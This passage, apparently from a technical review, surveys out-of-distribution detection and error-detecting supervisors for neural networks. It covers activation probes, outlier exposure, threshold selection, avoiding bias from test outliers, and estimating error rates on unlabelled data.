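Li and colleagues found both effects in real networks. They ran principal component analysis on inliers and outliers together to find the directions in which the features varied most. They then kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the best directions depended on the outliers. For the smaller vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made the distance worse at finding textures and iNaturalist plants.

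Describing the inliers more accurately does not solve the problem. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with one that treats every feature alike. The description fitted new inliers less and less well, yet its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. This is a problem for the 2019 hypothesis, because a designer can learn from the training set how inliers vary but not which of those variations to ignore.

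In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap with a different kind of signal. Balachandran switched off parts of a document-reading network at random and recorded 77 numbers describing how its features responded. One detector learned the normal pattern of these numbers from inliers alone. A linear classifier, used like the oracle above, learned from labelled inliers and outliers. In each row of the table, the outliers are a type of document removed from the network's training set.

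| Outliers | Detector fitted on inliers | Classifier trained with outlier labels | Mahalanobis distance on the ordinary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memos | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Résumés | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Forms | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Scientific documents | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

The gap was larger for newsgroup messages about Mac hardware, where the detectors fitted on inliers had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60 and the classifier reached 0.88. Across all 19 settings, which covered seven datasets, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.87 and 1.00. The features therefore contained the information needed to identify outliers, but the detectors could not use it without examples of outliers.

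### Uncertainty, ensembles and scale

Supervisors that use logits inherit any gaps in the features, because the network computes the logits from those features. Logits also reflect uncertainty about the class, which is not the same as being an outlier. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, so more than one label could be right and the network spreads its probability across labels. These pictures are inliers, but when Li and colleagues compared them with ImageNet-OOD, the logit scores had AUROCs of only about 0.6. Networks can also be confident on outliers. ImageNet networks were about as confident on pictures of stripes from the Textures set as on ordinary photographs, and the logit scores did no better than guessing.

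A common remedy is an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose answers the designer averages or compares. If the networks disagree, the training data may not determine the answer. Li and colleagues object that this kind of uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though a class missing from that set is still new to the networks. To illustrate this, they trained a final layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from the fixed features of a ResNet-18, using a distribution over plausible weights instead of a single set. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and outlier detection worsened, approaching the performance of a single set of weights.

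The experiment suits the argument because enough data can determine the weights of one linear layer. Whole networks are less constrained, and two of them can give the same answers for every familiar picture but different answers for an unfamiliar one. The result therefore does not show how well an ensemble of whole networks would do with a large training set.

Larger networks and more varied training data do help. With a threshold that accepts 95% of inliers, the softmax score missed 83% of ImageNet-OOD with a ResNet-18 and 56% with the largest version of DINOv2. Li and colleagues emphasise the errors that remain, since even with the largest DINOv2, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95 and the best ordinary detector's was lower still. They also compared 54 networks and found that more accurate ones generally had higher AUROCs. But some of the best networks, like EVA02-L, had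 already trained on ImageNet-21k, which contains the "new" classes in ImageNet-OOD.

### When missing a shift does no harm

These results concern recognising outliers, which matters most when the outliers belong to new classes. It can matter less under covariate shift. If a lorry in fog produces exactly the same features as a lorry in sunshine, no supervisor that reads those features can detect the fog, but the final layer also computes the same logits from them, so the network still classifies the image as a lorry. Li and colleagues similarly argue that because designers deliberately build networks to ignore changes that do not affect the label, it makes little sense to expect the outputs to signal those changes.

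One of their tests used BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a second dataset, SNLI, the usual scores missed about 95% of the outliers. But SNLI has the same task and the same three answers, and differs mainly in that its sentences come from image captions. BART may have answered many of these outliers correctly, in which case accepting them was right.

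Making a network react to unfamiliar inputs can also reduce its accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a chosen set of outliers, it got better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10%.

Identical features can also hide errors. If fog gives lorries the same features as cars, the network classifies them as cars, and a supervisor that uses only those features cannot detect the mistake. Only experiments can show how often this happens. In Shin and Kim's tests, softmax remained fairly good at finding errors under covariate shift, so those networks' outputs still contained a good deal of information about their mistakes.

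### Supervisors trained on activations

Activations are the values that a network's neurons, in any layer, produce for an input. A designer can train a small extra model to predict from these values whether the network is wrong. If the model is very simple, it is called a probe. Several studies from 2026 report that such models find errors that the network's output does not reveal. But if such a model has to learn from labelled failures, it uses information beyond the training set and the network, the two sources in the original hypothesis.

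#### Spectral analysis on CIFAR-10

Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, treated a ResNet-50's activations as a signal that changes from layer to layer. At five points in the network, a supervisor uses the short-time Fourier transform and wavelets to measure how the activations fluctuate at different scales, and computes simple statistics such as the mean and variance. A small neural network converts these measurements into a probability of failure. Training it required labelled failures. Arunan J began with ordinary images that the ResNet-50 had misclassified, then added rotated and noisy images, and finally adversarial ones.

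The average AUROC for finding errors was 0.79, compared with 0.51 for softmax, 0.53 for energy, 0.56 for ODIN and 0.33 for the Mahalanobis distance. But the three training runs in that average scored 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96, so one did no better than chance. With the smaller ResNet-18, the AUROC was 0.52. Removing the Fourier transform from the first run raised its AUROC from 0.91 to 0.96, which casts doubt on the idea that finding the errors depends on frequencies.

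The baselines are also suspiciously weak. Softmax usually detects errors on ordinary images much better than chance, so its AUROC of 0.51 suggests something was wrong with the test. The training and test failures both came from the CIFAR-10 validation set, and some images may be in both groups. The reported test also used only ordinary images, so it is not evidence about changed conditions.

#### A robot with a partly blocked view

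Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a change in conditions. OpenVLA is a network with 7 billion parameters that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In a simulator, it completed 57 of 100 attempts at five tasks. When a black rectangle covered part of the image, OpenVLA completed only 17.

They recorded the activations of one layer at every step and trained a linear probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. On failed attempts with the rectangle, the probe's AUROC was 0.972. For comparison, they made small random changes to the image and measured how much the robot's chosen movements varied. That measure had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

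The experiment's design partly explains the high figure. The probe learned from labelled failures with the same rectangle, and the test repeated the same tasks from the same starting positions with the same random seed. Mahato and Ren therefore describe the result as separating the steps in hindsight, not as predicting failures in new attempts. The test also compared steps only within failed attempts, where steps near a failure often come late, so the probe might have recognised how far a task had progressed.

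When the probe was tested, without retraining, on camera images that were shifted instead of covered, its AUROC fell to 0.689. A third change, to the colours, caused no failures, so the probe could not be tested on it.

False alarms were another problem. With a threshold set so that about 5% of steps in normal conditions would exceed it, the probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt. Some may have been justified, because OpenVLA also failed in 43% of its attempts with a clear view. But a robot that stopped at each warning would stop about three times per attempt, which would make it hard to use.

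Other work on robots does not use labelled failures. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make small random changes to a network's weights and measure how much the resulting movements differ. The method requires no training. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks with several kinds of shift, it had the highest average AUROC of the methods they compared. At least the score stays within the terms of the 2019 hypothesis. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses one part to recognise seven known types of change to OpenVLA's input and another to predict whether the robot will fail, two jobs that earlier detectors often mixed up.

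#### Language models that mix up a list

The directions that language model probes rely on often change when conditions do. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that estimate whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one task transferred poorly to others, especially for long answers, but a new probe trained on the new task could work well. The activations still contained information about correctness, but the relationship between activations and correctness had changed.

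*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that its non-linear probes, trained on one set of quiz questions, beat conventional probes in five of six tests on two other sets.

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, trained a probe to read the right answer from a model's activations instead of looking for signs of failure. Each prompt gives the model eight pairs, such as a person and a duty, followed by 64 random tokens, and then asks for one person's duty. The model sometimes names the wrong duty. The probe is trained on prompts for which the experimenters know the answer, so it needs ordinary labelled examples but no labelled failures.

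When the models answered wrongly, the probe still found the right duty about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight. The supervisor compares the probe's answer with the model's. When the probe is confident, the anomaly score is high if the two answers differ and low if they agree.

Across 16 models, this score's AUROC for finding errors was 0.079 higher than the model's own confidence achieved. The probe's confidence alone improved AUROC by only 0.003, so the gain came from comparing the two answers. Ravulapalli and colleagues then tested six models under new conditions without retraining the probes. The averages below come from their results for each model.

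| Condition | Average AUROC gain over the model's confidence | Models with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.120 | 6 of 6 |
| New people and duties | 0.110 | 6 of 6 |
| New filler text | 0.104 | 6 of 6 |
| New amount of interference | 0.086 | 6 of 6 |
| New people, duties and filler text | 0.074 | 5 of 6 |
| New amount of interference and filler text | 0.073 | 5 of 6 |

The gain averaged 0.100 across the three single shifts, with a 95% interval from 0.065 to 0.136. This is good evidence that information from inside a network can remain useful after a shift. However, the task was artificial, with one-token answers, and the results under shift compare the probe only with the model's confidence, which is not the hardest baseline to beat. Another baseline that needs no probe is entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. In the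 main test, the probe's advantage over entropy was only 0.025, with an interval that included zero.

#### Checking for the runway in a landing image

In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to monitor a network's internal picture of the situation as well as its input and output. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, built a supervisor for this purpose, which rejects a prediction if the features that the network relies on are absent. They call an input without those features "out-of-model-scope", the term that Guérin and colleagues use for any input the network gets wrong. The two definitions can give different results, because a network may find every feature it needs and still put the runway in the wrong place.

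The supervisor works in four steps:

1. A vision transformer learns to locate the four corners of a runway. Its training images come from four sources that differ in visual style.
2. An algorithm breaks the network's features down into 512 recurring patterns, using at most eight of them to describe each part of an image.
3. Patterns that occur about equally often in all four sources count as content, such as runway edges and markings. The other half count as style, such as the colours typical of one source.
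4. The supervisor checks which patterns are active in the parts of the image that most influence the output. Each selected pattern adds to the evidence that the network can do its job, and too little evidence leads to rejection.

Content patterns accounted for 82% of the network's total reliance on patterns. Valentin and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses the runway itself rather than the picture's style. However, a second network, trained from scratch, had almost the same share (80%) but a much larger average error (7.4 pixels against 4.4), so a high share does not guarantee accurate predictions. The sorting could also be wrong if all four sources have something in common, such as clear skies, because a pattern for clear skies would then count as content.

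To train and test the supervisor, Valentin and colleagues cropped two kinds of picture from the same images, one with the runway in view and one with all four runway corners outside the frame. Using only 34 of the 512 patterns, the supervisor told them apart with an AUROC of 0.96. Training it required labelled examples of inputs on which the network was bound to fail, though not a record of the network's past mistakes, and the test used the same kind of input. They did not compare the supervisor with a simpler score such as the Mahalanobis distance.

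The result shows that the network's features reveal whether a runway is in view. It is harder to tell whether they also reveal when the network has misplaced a corner. On test images with a runway, the median error was 1.9 pixels, but the mean was 4.4 because the network made large errors on a minority of them, often where something hid part of the runway. The experiment did not test whether the supervisor would reject those images.

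## How does outlier data bias a supervisor, and can it be kept out?

The runway supervisor was trained and tested on the same kind of pictures, so its AUROC shows that it recognises a missing runway, but not how it would respond to a dirty lens. Henriksson and colleagues attached a condition about this problem to their 2019 hypothesis: no bias from the outlier set may get into the supervisor.

Outliers can get in at several stages. Suppose the designer of the motorway supervisor has a set of foggy pictures.

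- The designer may train the network or the supervisor on them, as examples of what to reject.
- The designer may try many parameter settings and keep the ones that work best on the foggy pictures.
- The foggy pictures may determine the threshold.
- The designer may compare several supervisors on the foggy pictures and install the winner.
- Even without the foggy pictures, the training set may contain sunny pictures that the network gets wrong, and the designer may include them in the description of normal inputs.

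A supervisor for foggy roads ought to work in fog, so the designer can reasonably use the foggy pictures to build it. This becomes a problem when the designer also tests the supervisor on those pictures or others much like them. It helps to distinguish tuning outliers, which the designer uses to build or adjust the supervisor, from test outliers, which the designer uses to measure how well it works.

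### Training on outliers

In outlier exposure, a designer trains the classifier on inliers and outliers together. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. The network learns to predict the right class for each inlier, as usual, and to spread its probability evenly over all the classes for each outlier. Li and colleagues give a training loss equivalent to this:

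L = average of −log p(correct class) over inliers + α · average of −(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ over outliers

Here pᵢ is the probability of class i, K is the number of classes, and α sets how much the outliers count. If the vehicle classifier gives an outlier logits of 6, 2 and 1, the outlier's term is about 3.02. If the three probabilities are equal, the term reaches its minimum, about 1.10. Training therefore lowers the top probability on outliers, so a plain softmax supervisor can reject them.

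On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure cut the softmax supervisor's FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5%. To avoid bias, Hendrycks and colleagues kept the training outliers separate from the test outliers and used a third group of outliers to choose settings. Their code repository, *outlier exposure* (2019), offers 300,000 random images from which they removed pictures of classes in CIFAR, Places and LSUN. The last two are collections of scenes that often serve as test outliers. They also found that artificial outliers made from noise were of little use because the network memorised them.

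The choice of training outliers still matters. After Li and colleagues exposed their CIFAR-10 network to natural photographs, it was no better at detecting handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs. It lost accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures as well as under covariate shift, as described earlier.

The dependence on the outliers used in training is clearer when a network has an extra class for them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines and to put cups and skyscrapers into a third class for outliers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as outliers but failed on animals such as hamsters, which have more in common with a porcupine than with a cup. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for plant disease classifiers, calls an explicit outlier class "an upper bound of sorts" on what a designer can achieve when the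 outliers are known in advance.

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) illustrates the cause with points on a plane. A classifier trained to separate inliers from outliers puts its boundary between the two groups. This boundary also works for new outliers if the training outliers represent them well. But if the training outliers all lie on one side of the inliers, the boundary leaves the other side open, and the classifier may accept new outliers there as inliers. A method that uses outliers only to help draw a compact region around the inliers works in both cases. *GAFD-CC* (2025) gives the same risk, a bias toward the kinds of outlier seen in training, as a reason not to use outlier data.

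Evidence from street scenes is more favourable. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) describes a detector trained on road pictures with strange objects painted in. ChatGPT proposed 90 classes of object without reference to the test sets, but 20 of them also appear in those sets. Removing those 20 classes from training lowered the main detector's performance by at most 1.5 percentage points, although another detector lost 4.1 points on one test set. Removing 20 classes that appear in no test set lowered the main detector's performance by less than 1 point. The paper attributes the losses to a less varied training set, not to the loss of overlap with the test sets. Variety can't be the whole explanation if removing the shared classes did more damage than removing the others, but the main detector clearly did not depend on having seen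 the test objects.

Overlap in style can help as much as overlap in content, because a network may learn to reject pictures that come from a different collection. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a test that removes this clue from training by using 100 ImageNet classes as inliers and 800 others as training outliers. Ordinary outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 69% and an AUROC of 0.86. A new version, RecOE, had a better FPR95 of 64% but a worse AUROC of 0.81.

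Whether outlier exposure violates the 2019 condition is debatable. Once the outliers are in the training set, anything the network learns from them is literally information from the training set. Outlier exposure would still violate a strict reading of the condition, but it would meet a looser one if the test outliers are of a different kind from the training outliers.

### Testing on a third dataset

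Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) measured how much a test can overstate a supervisor's accuracy in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. They trained an ordinary image network to separate one dataset of inliers from one dataset of outliers, and it was almost always right on those datasets. When they replaced the outliers with a third dataset, new to the network, its average accuracy dropped to 68%. Half of the test images were inliers, so guessing would have scored 50%. If the network still accepted nearly all the inliers, it must have caught only about 36% of the new outliers.

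For example, a network that learns to separate sunny motorway pictures from foggy ones can rely on a single clue, such as how grey the picture is. It may well accept a night picture, because that is dark rather than grey.

Shafaei and colleagues turned the comparison into a standard test:

1. Train the classifier, and whatever else the supervisor needs, on one part of the inlier dataset.
2. Use new inliers and one outlier dataset to set everything that is still open, such as the threshold.
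3. Measure the accuracy on further inliers and a different outlier dataset.
4. Repeat this for every suitable combination of datasets and average the results.

The datasets ranged from handwritten digits and items of clothing to photographs and random noise. They formed 46 pairs for the conventional test and 308 combinations of three for the new one. Shafaei and colleagues ran each method on all 308 combinations, which took more than 10,000 experiments.

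Methods that did well with two datasets did much worse with three, and the drop was generally largest for the most flexible methods. The more ways a method has of fitting the tuning outliers, the more likely it is to rely on something that the next outliers lack. A softmax supervisor has only one number to set in step 2, its threshold, so the tuning outliers can't change which images get a high score. A method that learns a separate weight for each logit can fit those weights to the tuning outliers. A whole network can use any difference between the two datasets, including ones unrelated to the objects in the pictures, such as sharpness or typical colours.

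ODIN, which has few settings, did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%. That average is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on which datasets were in the collection. The test also measures how well supervisors find outliers, not errors. Neither weakness affects the main result, because the two-dataset test has both and still gave much higher scores.

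### A search over the test outliers

In their follow-up study, Henriksson and colleagues may have let outlier data influence their choice of parameters. They wanted one setup per network that would work for every outlier set. They tried 168 combinations for ODIN (eight temperatures and 21 perturbation sizes) and 50 for OpenMax. For each method, they kept the combination with the best average AUROC.

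Computing this AUROC requires outliers, and the paper mentions no outlier sets apart from the three in the test. The group therefore probably averaged over the same sets that supplied the test results, although the paper doesn't say so explicitly. It is also unclear how often they tuned, since one passage says they tuned once per method and another says they ran one search per network.

If the search did use the test outliers, it conflicted with the group's own condition, even on the looser reading. The damage would be limited, because a single setup can't fit all three sets closely. The bias would also have favoured ODIN and OpenMax over plain softmax, which has nothing to tune, yet neither reliably beat it. A cleaner test might have made both methods look worse.

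### Tuning on held-out classes

Mondal and colleagues found that the choice of tuning outliers can even change the ranking of detectors. The OpenOOD benchmark standardizes this choice by supplying tuning images from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR networks and from OpenImage-O for ImageNet networks. But the benchmark also draws test outliers from both collections, so even if no image occurs twice, a detector is tuned on one of the kinds of outlier used to test it.

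To avoid this, Mondal and colleagues make tuning outliers out of the training set:

1. Choose some of the training classes at random and set them aside. For CIFAR-10 they tried between one and five classes, and for ImageNet between 50 and 300.
2. Train a new copy of the network on the remaining classes only.
3. Treat pictures from the missing classes as outliers and pictures from the remaining classes as inliers.
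4. Repeat with other random choices, ten times for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky selection.
5. Search for the detector settings with the best average AUROC over all these copies.
6. Draw fresh samples, compare the results for different numbers of missing classes, and keep the best number.
7. Use the resulting settings with the original network, which has trained on all the classes.

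This satisfies even the strict reading of the 2019 condition, because it uses no outside data at any point. But it requires training many extra networks, 50 for the CIFAR-10 experiments and 30 for each architecture in the ImageNet ones. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that this could take too much computation for large language models or for networks that label every pixel.

They compared the method with two easily made substitutes for outliers, images of random noise and training images with small adversarial changes. On a CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 as the test outliers, ReAct, which has one parameter, had an AUROC of 0.858 after tuning on noise and 0.864 after tuning on held-out classes. VRA, a related method with three parameters, had an AUROC of 0.718 after tuning on noise and 0.862 after tuning on held-out classes. VRA's extra parameters gave it more opportunity to fit the noise,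 which is consistent with what Shafaei and colleagues found about flexible methods.

On ImageNet, the new method's results are weaker than described in the paper's text. With a ResNet-50, the paper's table shows that the new method gave PLF, a detector with seven parameters, its best AUROC on three of the five outlier sets, not all five as stated in the text. Tuning on noise did better on Textures and, narrowly, on OpenImage-O. For VRA on the same network, the new method was best on two of the five sets.

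Mondal and colleagues also compared held-out classes with OpenOOD's tuning outliers. The table shows the AUROC for the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, first with OpenOOD's outliers and then with held-out classes.

| Detector | Parameters | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 0.774 / 0.774 | 0.937 / 0.926 |
| ASH | 1 | 0.782 / 0.782 | 0.957 / 0.953 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 0.711 / 0.715 | 0.902 / 0.899 |
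| VRA | 3 | 0.778 / 0.753 | 0.949 / 0.919 |
| PLF | 7 | 0.768 / 0.781 | 0.953 / 0.919 |

For near outliers, held-out classes did about as well as real outliers, except with VRA. For far outliers they did worse with every detector, and the same was true on a 200-class version of ImageNet. One likely reason is that OpenImage-O is among the far test sets, which gave the detectors that used real outliers an unfair advantage. The other likely reason is that a class held out of ImageNet resembles the other ImageNet classes, so it prepares a detector for near outliers but not for far ones.

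Held-out classes also simulate only new kinds of object. If the designer removes lorries from the motorway training set, lorries become unknown objects, but the pictures of them still show sunny roads. The designer can't use them to learn how scores behave in fog or at night, when the objects are familiar and the network may still classify them correctly. A designer could hold out rainy pictures in the same way, but only if the training set included some.

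### Setting the threshold

Even a supervisor with no other settings needs a threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied which data a designer should use to set it. They combined three inlier datasets, two network architectures and four methods (softmax, energy, the Mahalanobis distance and boxes) into 24 supervisors. They tested each on nine threats, namely three sets of new classes, three image corruptions and three adversarial attacks. The supervisors had to find wrong predictions, not outliers.

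In each of the 216 cases, they set the threshold on four different collections of images:

- inliers only
- inliers and other images of the threat in the test
- inliers and the eight other threats
- inliers and all nine threats

Every collection contains both right and wrong predictions, because the networks also misclassify some inliers. A program tries each possible threshold and keeps the one that scores best on some measure. Dang and colleagues used two measures. The g-mean is the square root of recall times specificity, where recall is the share of errors that the supervisor rejects and specificity is the share of correct predictions that it accepts. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of rejected predictions that are errors. In 116 of 864 cases in early trials, the threshold with the best F1 was so low that the supervisor rejected everything.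 Dang and colleagues therefore rebalanced the data for F1 by repeating examples of whichever kind of prediction, right or wrong, was rarer.

Thresholds based on inliers and the threat the supervisor would face performed best. Adding the eight other threats made them worse, and with those eight included, leaving out the right threat made no significant difference.

A designer who doesn't know the threat has to choose between inliers alone and inliers with a mixture of other threats. Inliers alone did better with a threshold set by g-mean, and the mixture did better with one set by F1. When Dang and colleagues compared the better version of each, inliers alone did clearly better on g-mean (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰), and there was no significant difference on F1 (p = 0.2). Each version had an advantage on the measure used to set its threshold, so the F1 result also favors inliers alone. The first p-value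 probably overstates the evidence, because the 216 cases share only three datasets and six trained networks. It also reflects the consistency of the difference rather than its size.

Thresholds are usually set to accept 95% of normal inputs. Even with inliers alone, thresholds chosen by g-mean did better on both measures than a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions. Inlier labels, which designers usually have, are therefore worth using.

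#### Why a mixture misplaces the threshold

Adding examples of more threats can make the threshold worse, because right and wrong predictions fall at different anomaly scores under different threats. An invented example shows the effect.

| Predictions | Number | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Right, in fog | 100 | 2 |
| Wrong, in fog | 80 | 4 |
| Right, in glare | 100 | 6 |
| Wrong, unknown objects | 120 | 8 |

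A designer who tunes on fog alone puts the threshold at 3, which perfectly separates correct predictions from errors there. No threshold does that for the whole mixture. At 3, the supervisor catches every error but also rejects all 100 correct predictions in glare, which gives an F1 of 0.80 and a g-mean of 0.71. At 7, it accepts every correct prediction but misses all 80 errors in fog, which gives an F1 of 0.75 and a g-mean of 0.77. Tuning for F1 therefore gives a threshold of 3, while tuning for g-mean gives 7.

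Dang and colleagues found both failures in one of their cases, an adversarial attack on a CIFAR-10 network with a Mahalanobis supervisor. Some threats in the mixture changed images a lot without causing errors, and others caused errors with changes too small to see. Choosing the threshold by F1 made it too low, and choosing it by g-mean made it too high.

### Picking the winner

A designer can keep outliers out of the training, the parameters and the threshold, and still use them to decide which supervisor to install. This can lead to a poor choice. Mondal and colleagues compared five detectors for the ImageNet ResNet-50, all tuned on held-out classes. A designer choosing by AUROC on Textures would have installed nearest neighbours, which scored highest there at 0.97. But it scored lowest on the other two far sets, with 0.86 on the plants in iNaturalist and 0.87 on OpenImage-O. It also came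 last on SSB-hard, and on NINCO it was practically level with VRA at the bottom.

Inspecting a supervisor's mistakes can also let information about the outliers into its design. In 2019, Henriksson and colleagues noted that their softmax supervisor would improve a lot if it could remove the outliers with scores below 0.4, and they suggested inspecting those images to learn why it failed on them. This is sensible engineering, but once a designer changes the supervisor in response, the inspected images have become tuning outliers, and a fair test needs different ones.

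The same bias can affect a whole field. If researchers mostly publish the methods that do best on a few standard outlier sets, the published methods will suit those sets even if no researcher tuned on them.

### Removing the network's own mistakes

Misclassified pictures in the training set cause a different kind of bias. They make the supervisor more likely to accept similar mistakes, rather than inflating a test score.

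Guérin and colleagues measured the effect with the box method, using one box per class. Their ResNet-34 misclassified only 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, or about 0.25%, but even a few odd pictures can make a box much larger. They built the boxes with and without the misclassified pictures and compared the two sets in 54 scenarios.

| Boxes built from | Mean recall | Mean precision |
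|---|---|---|
| All training pictures | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Correctly classified pictures only | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The smaller boxes caught slightly more errors, and the improvement was consistent across scenarios (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹). Mean precision was the same to two decimal places, but it was slightly worse in the paired test (p = 1.6 × 10⁻³). Cleaning the training set is therefore an easy but small improvement, and it adds a few needless rejections. Guérin and colleagues expect it to help other supervisors too, but they tested only boxes, which are unusually sensitive to single pictures, whereas a class mean over thousands of pictures would hardly change.

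### When a safety analysis names the threat

A designer who excludes all outliers loses useful information, since the best thresholds in Dang and colleagues' experiments came from examples of the threat the supervisor would face. A safety analysis is meant to find such threats before the car meets them. If the analysis of a motorway function identifies fog as a serious hazard, the designer should be allowed to use examples of fog when setting the threshold.

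Henriksson and colleagues proposed testing a supervisor on pairs of simulated scenes. Changing the colour of the surrounding traffic should not affect the supervisor's decision. Adding heavy fog or replacing the paved road with gravel could test whether it reacts, depending on the conditions in which the car is supposed to work.

Dang and colleagues object that a designer who has examples of a threat would normally add them to the network's training data, and then the threat is no longer unforeseen. Training on examples is often the better remedy for fog, since a lorry in fog is still a lorry and the network can learn to recognise it. It works less well for a horse or a fallen ladder, which belongs to none of the network's classes. The network may also still make mistakes in dense fog after training on it, and the supervisor then has to catch those.

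The sources give conflicting advice on how varied the tuning outliers should be. Shafaei and colleagues recommend the largest variety available, and the street-scene detector also benefited from variety, but Dang and colleagues found that a mixture of unrelated threats did harm. The advice probably differs because the outliers serve different purposes. A method with many parameters needs variety, or it will fit the peculiarities of one outlier set. A single threshold can't adapt to each threat, so every unrelated threat moves it away from the best value for the others. Dang and colleagues suggest using groups of closely related threats, chosen through a safety analysis, but they did not test this.

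### Keeping tuning and test outliers apart

These results suggest a procedure for a designer who wants to use known threats without spoiling the test.

1. Sort the available outliers into groups by kind and source, such as fog, night, animals and lost cargo. Splitting a single set of foggy pictures into two halves is not enough, because both halves show the same kind of fog.
2. Put some whole groups away for the final test before designing anything, and remove from the other groups any classes that also occur in the test groups. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a benchmark with a similar rule, in which training outliers must come from a different group than the test outliers.
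3. Build one version of the supervisor without any outliers. Use correctly classified training pictures for its description of normal inputs, held-out classes for its parameters, and new labelled inliers for its threshold.
4. If the safety analysis has identified a threat, build a second version with that threat among the tuning outliers.
5. Choose between methods by rotating the tuning groups, as in the three-dataset test. Tune on one group, measure on another, and then swap them.
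6. Fix the score, the parameters and the threshold, and run the final test once. Report the result for new examples of the known threat separately from the result for the unseen groups, and give the worst group as well as the average.
7. If anyone changes the supervisor after seeing the results, count the test groups as tuning outliers from then on and collect new ones. A new version of the network also needs a new test.

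## Can the error rate in new conditions be estimated without labels?

Even a carefully separated test covers only conditions that someone has already collected and labelled. To support the estimation reading of the hypothesis, an engineer would have to estimate the error rate on new, unlabelled pictures, such as those from an hour of driving in fog. This is in one respect easier than supervising single predictions, because the engineer needs to know only how many predictions are wrong, not which ones, so mistakes about individual pictures can cancel out.

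### Average thresholded confidence

The simplest estimate uses the network's average top probability. If that average is 0.90, the estimated error rate is 10%. But networks are often overconfident, which makes the estimate too low.

Garg and colleagues replaced the average with a count in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Their method, average thresholded confidence, works like this:

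1. Run the network on 1,000 labelled inliers that it did not train on, and count the errors. Suppose there are 80.
2. Sort these inliers by top probability and place a threshold so that exactly 80 of them, or 8%, fall below it.
3. Run the network on 1,000 unlabelled pictures from the new conditions. If 230 fall below the same threshold, the estimated error rate is 23%.

The 80 inliers below the threshold may not be the same 80 that the network gets wrong. Some predictions above the threshold are wrong and some below it are right, and the threshold makes these two groups the same size on the labelled inliers. The estimate for the new pictures is correct only if the two groups are also the same size there. The invented numbers below show what happens when they aren't.

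| Predictions | Labelled inliers | Fog, groups still equal | Fog, more confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold, wrong | 50 | 170 | 170 |
| Below the threshold, right | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Above the threshold, wrong | 30 | 60 | 200 |
| Above the threshold, right | 890 | 710 | 570 |
| Estimated error rate | 8% | 23% | 23% |
| True error rate | 8% | 23% | 37% |

The engineer sees 230 pictures below the threshold in both kinds of fog and cannot tell the two kinds apart. The true number of errors minus the estimate always equals the number of errors above the threshold minus the number of correct predictions below it.

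When a supervisor is in use, the engineer wants to know the error rate among the predictions it accepts. Suppose the supervisor rejects everything below the threshold, leaving 920 inliers with 30 errors. The engineer can set a second, higher threshold so that 30 of these inliers fall below it, then count how many accepted pictures fall below it in fog. If 60 of the 770 accepted foggy pictures do, the estimated error rate is about 8%. This is correct for the middle column, but in the last column 26% of the accepted predictions are wrong.

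Garg and colleagues found that their estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. Their estimates were least accurate for new subpopulations, in which a known class appears in unfamiliar forms, such as dog breeds missing from the training set. Garg and colleagues also proved that every method of this kind depends on some assumption about the shift.

The assumption fails completely for novel inputs, because even the most confident predictions on them are wrong. In the 2019 test on Tiny ImageNet by Henriksson's group, every outlier counted as an error, but the threshold that rejected 5% of inliers caught only 28% of the outliers. Average thresholded confidence would have set a slightly stricter threshold, to match the network's 8.1% error rate on inliers, but its estimate of the error rate would still have been far too low.

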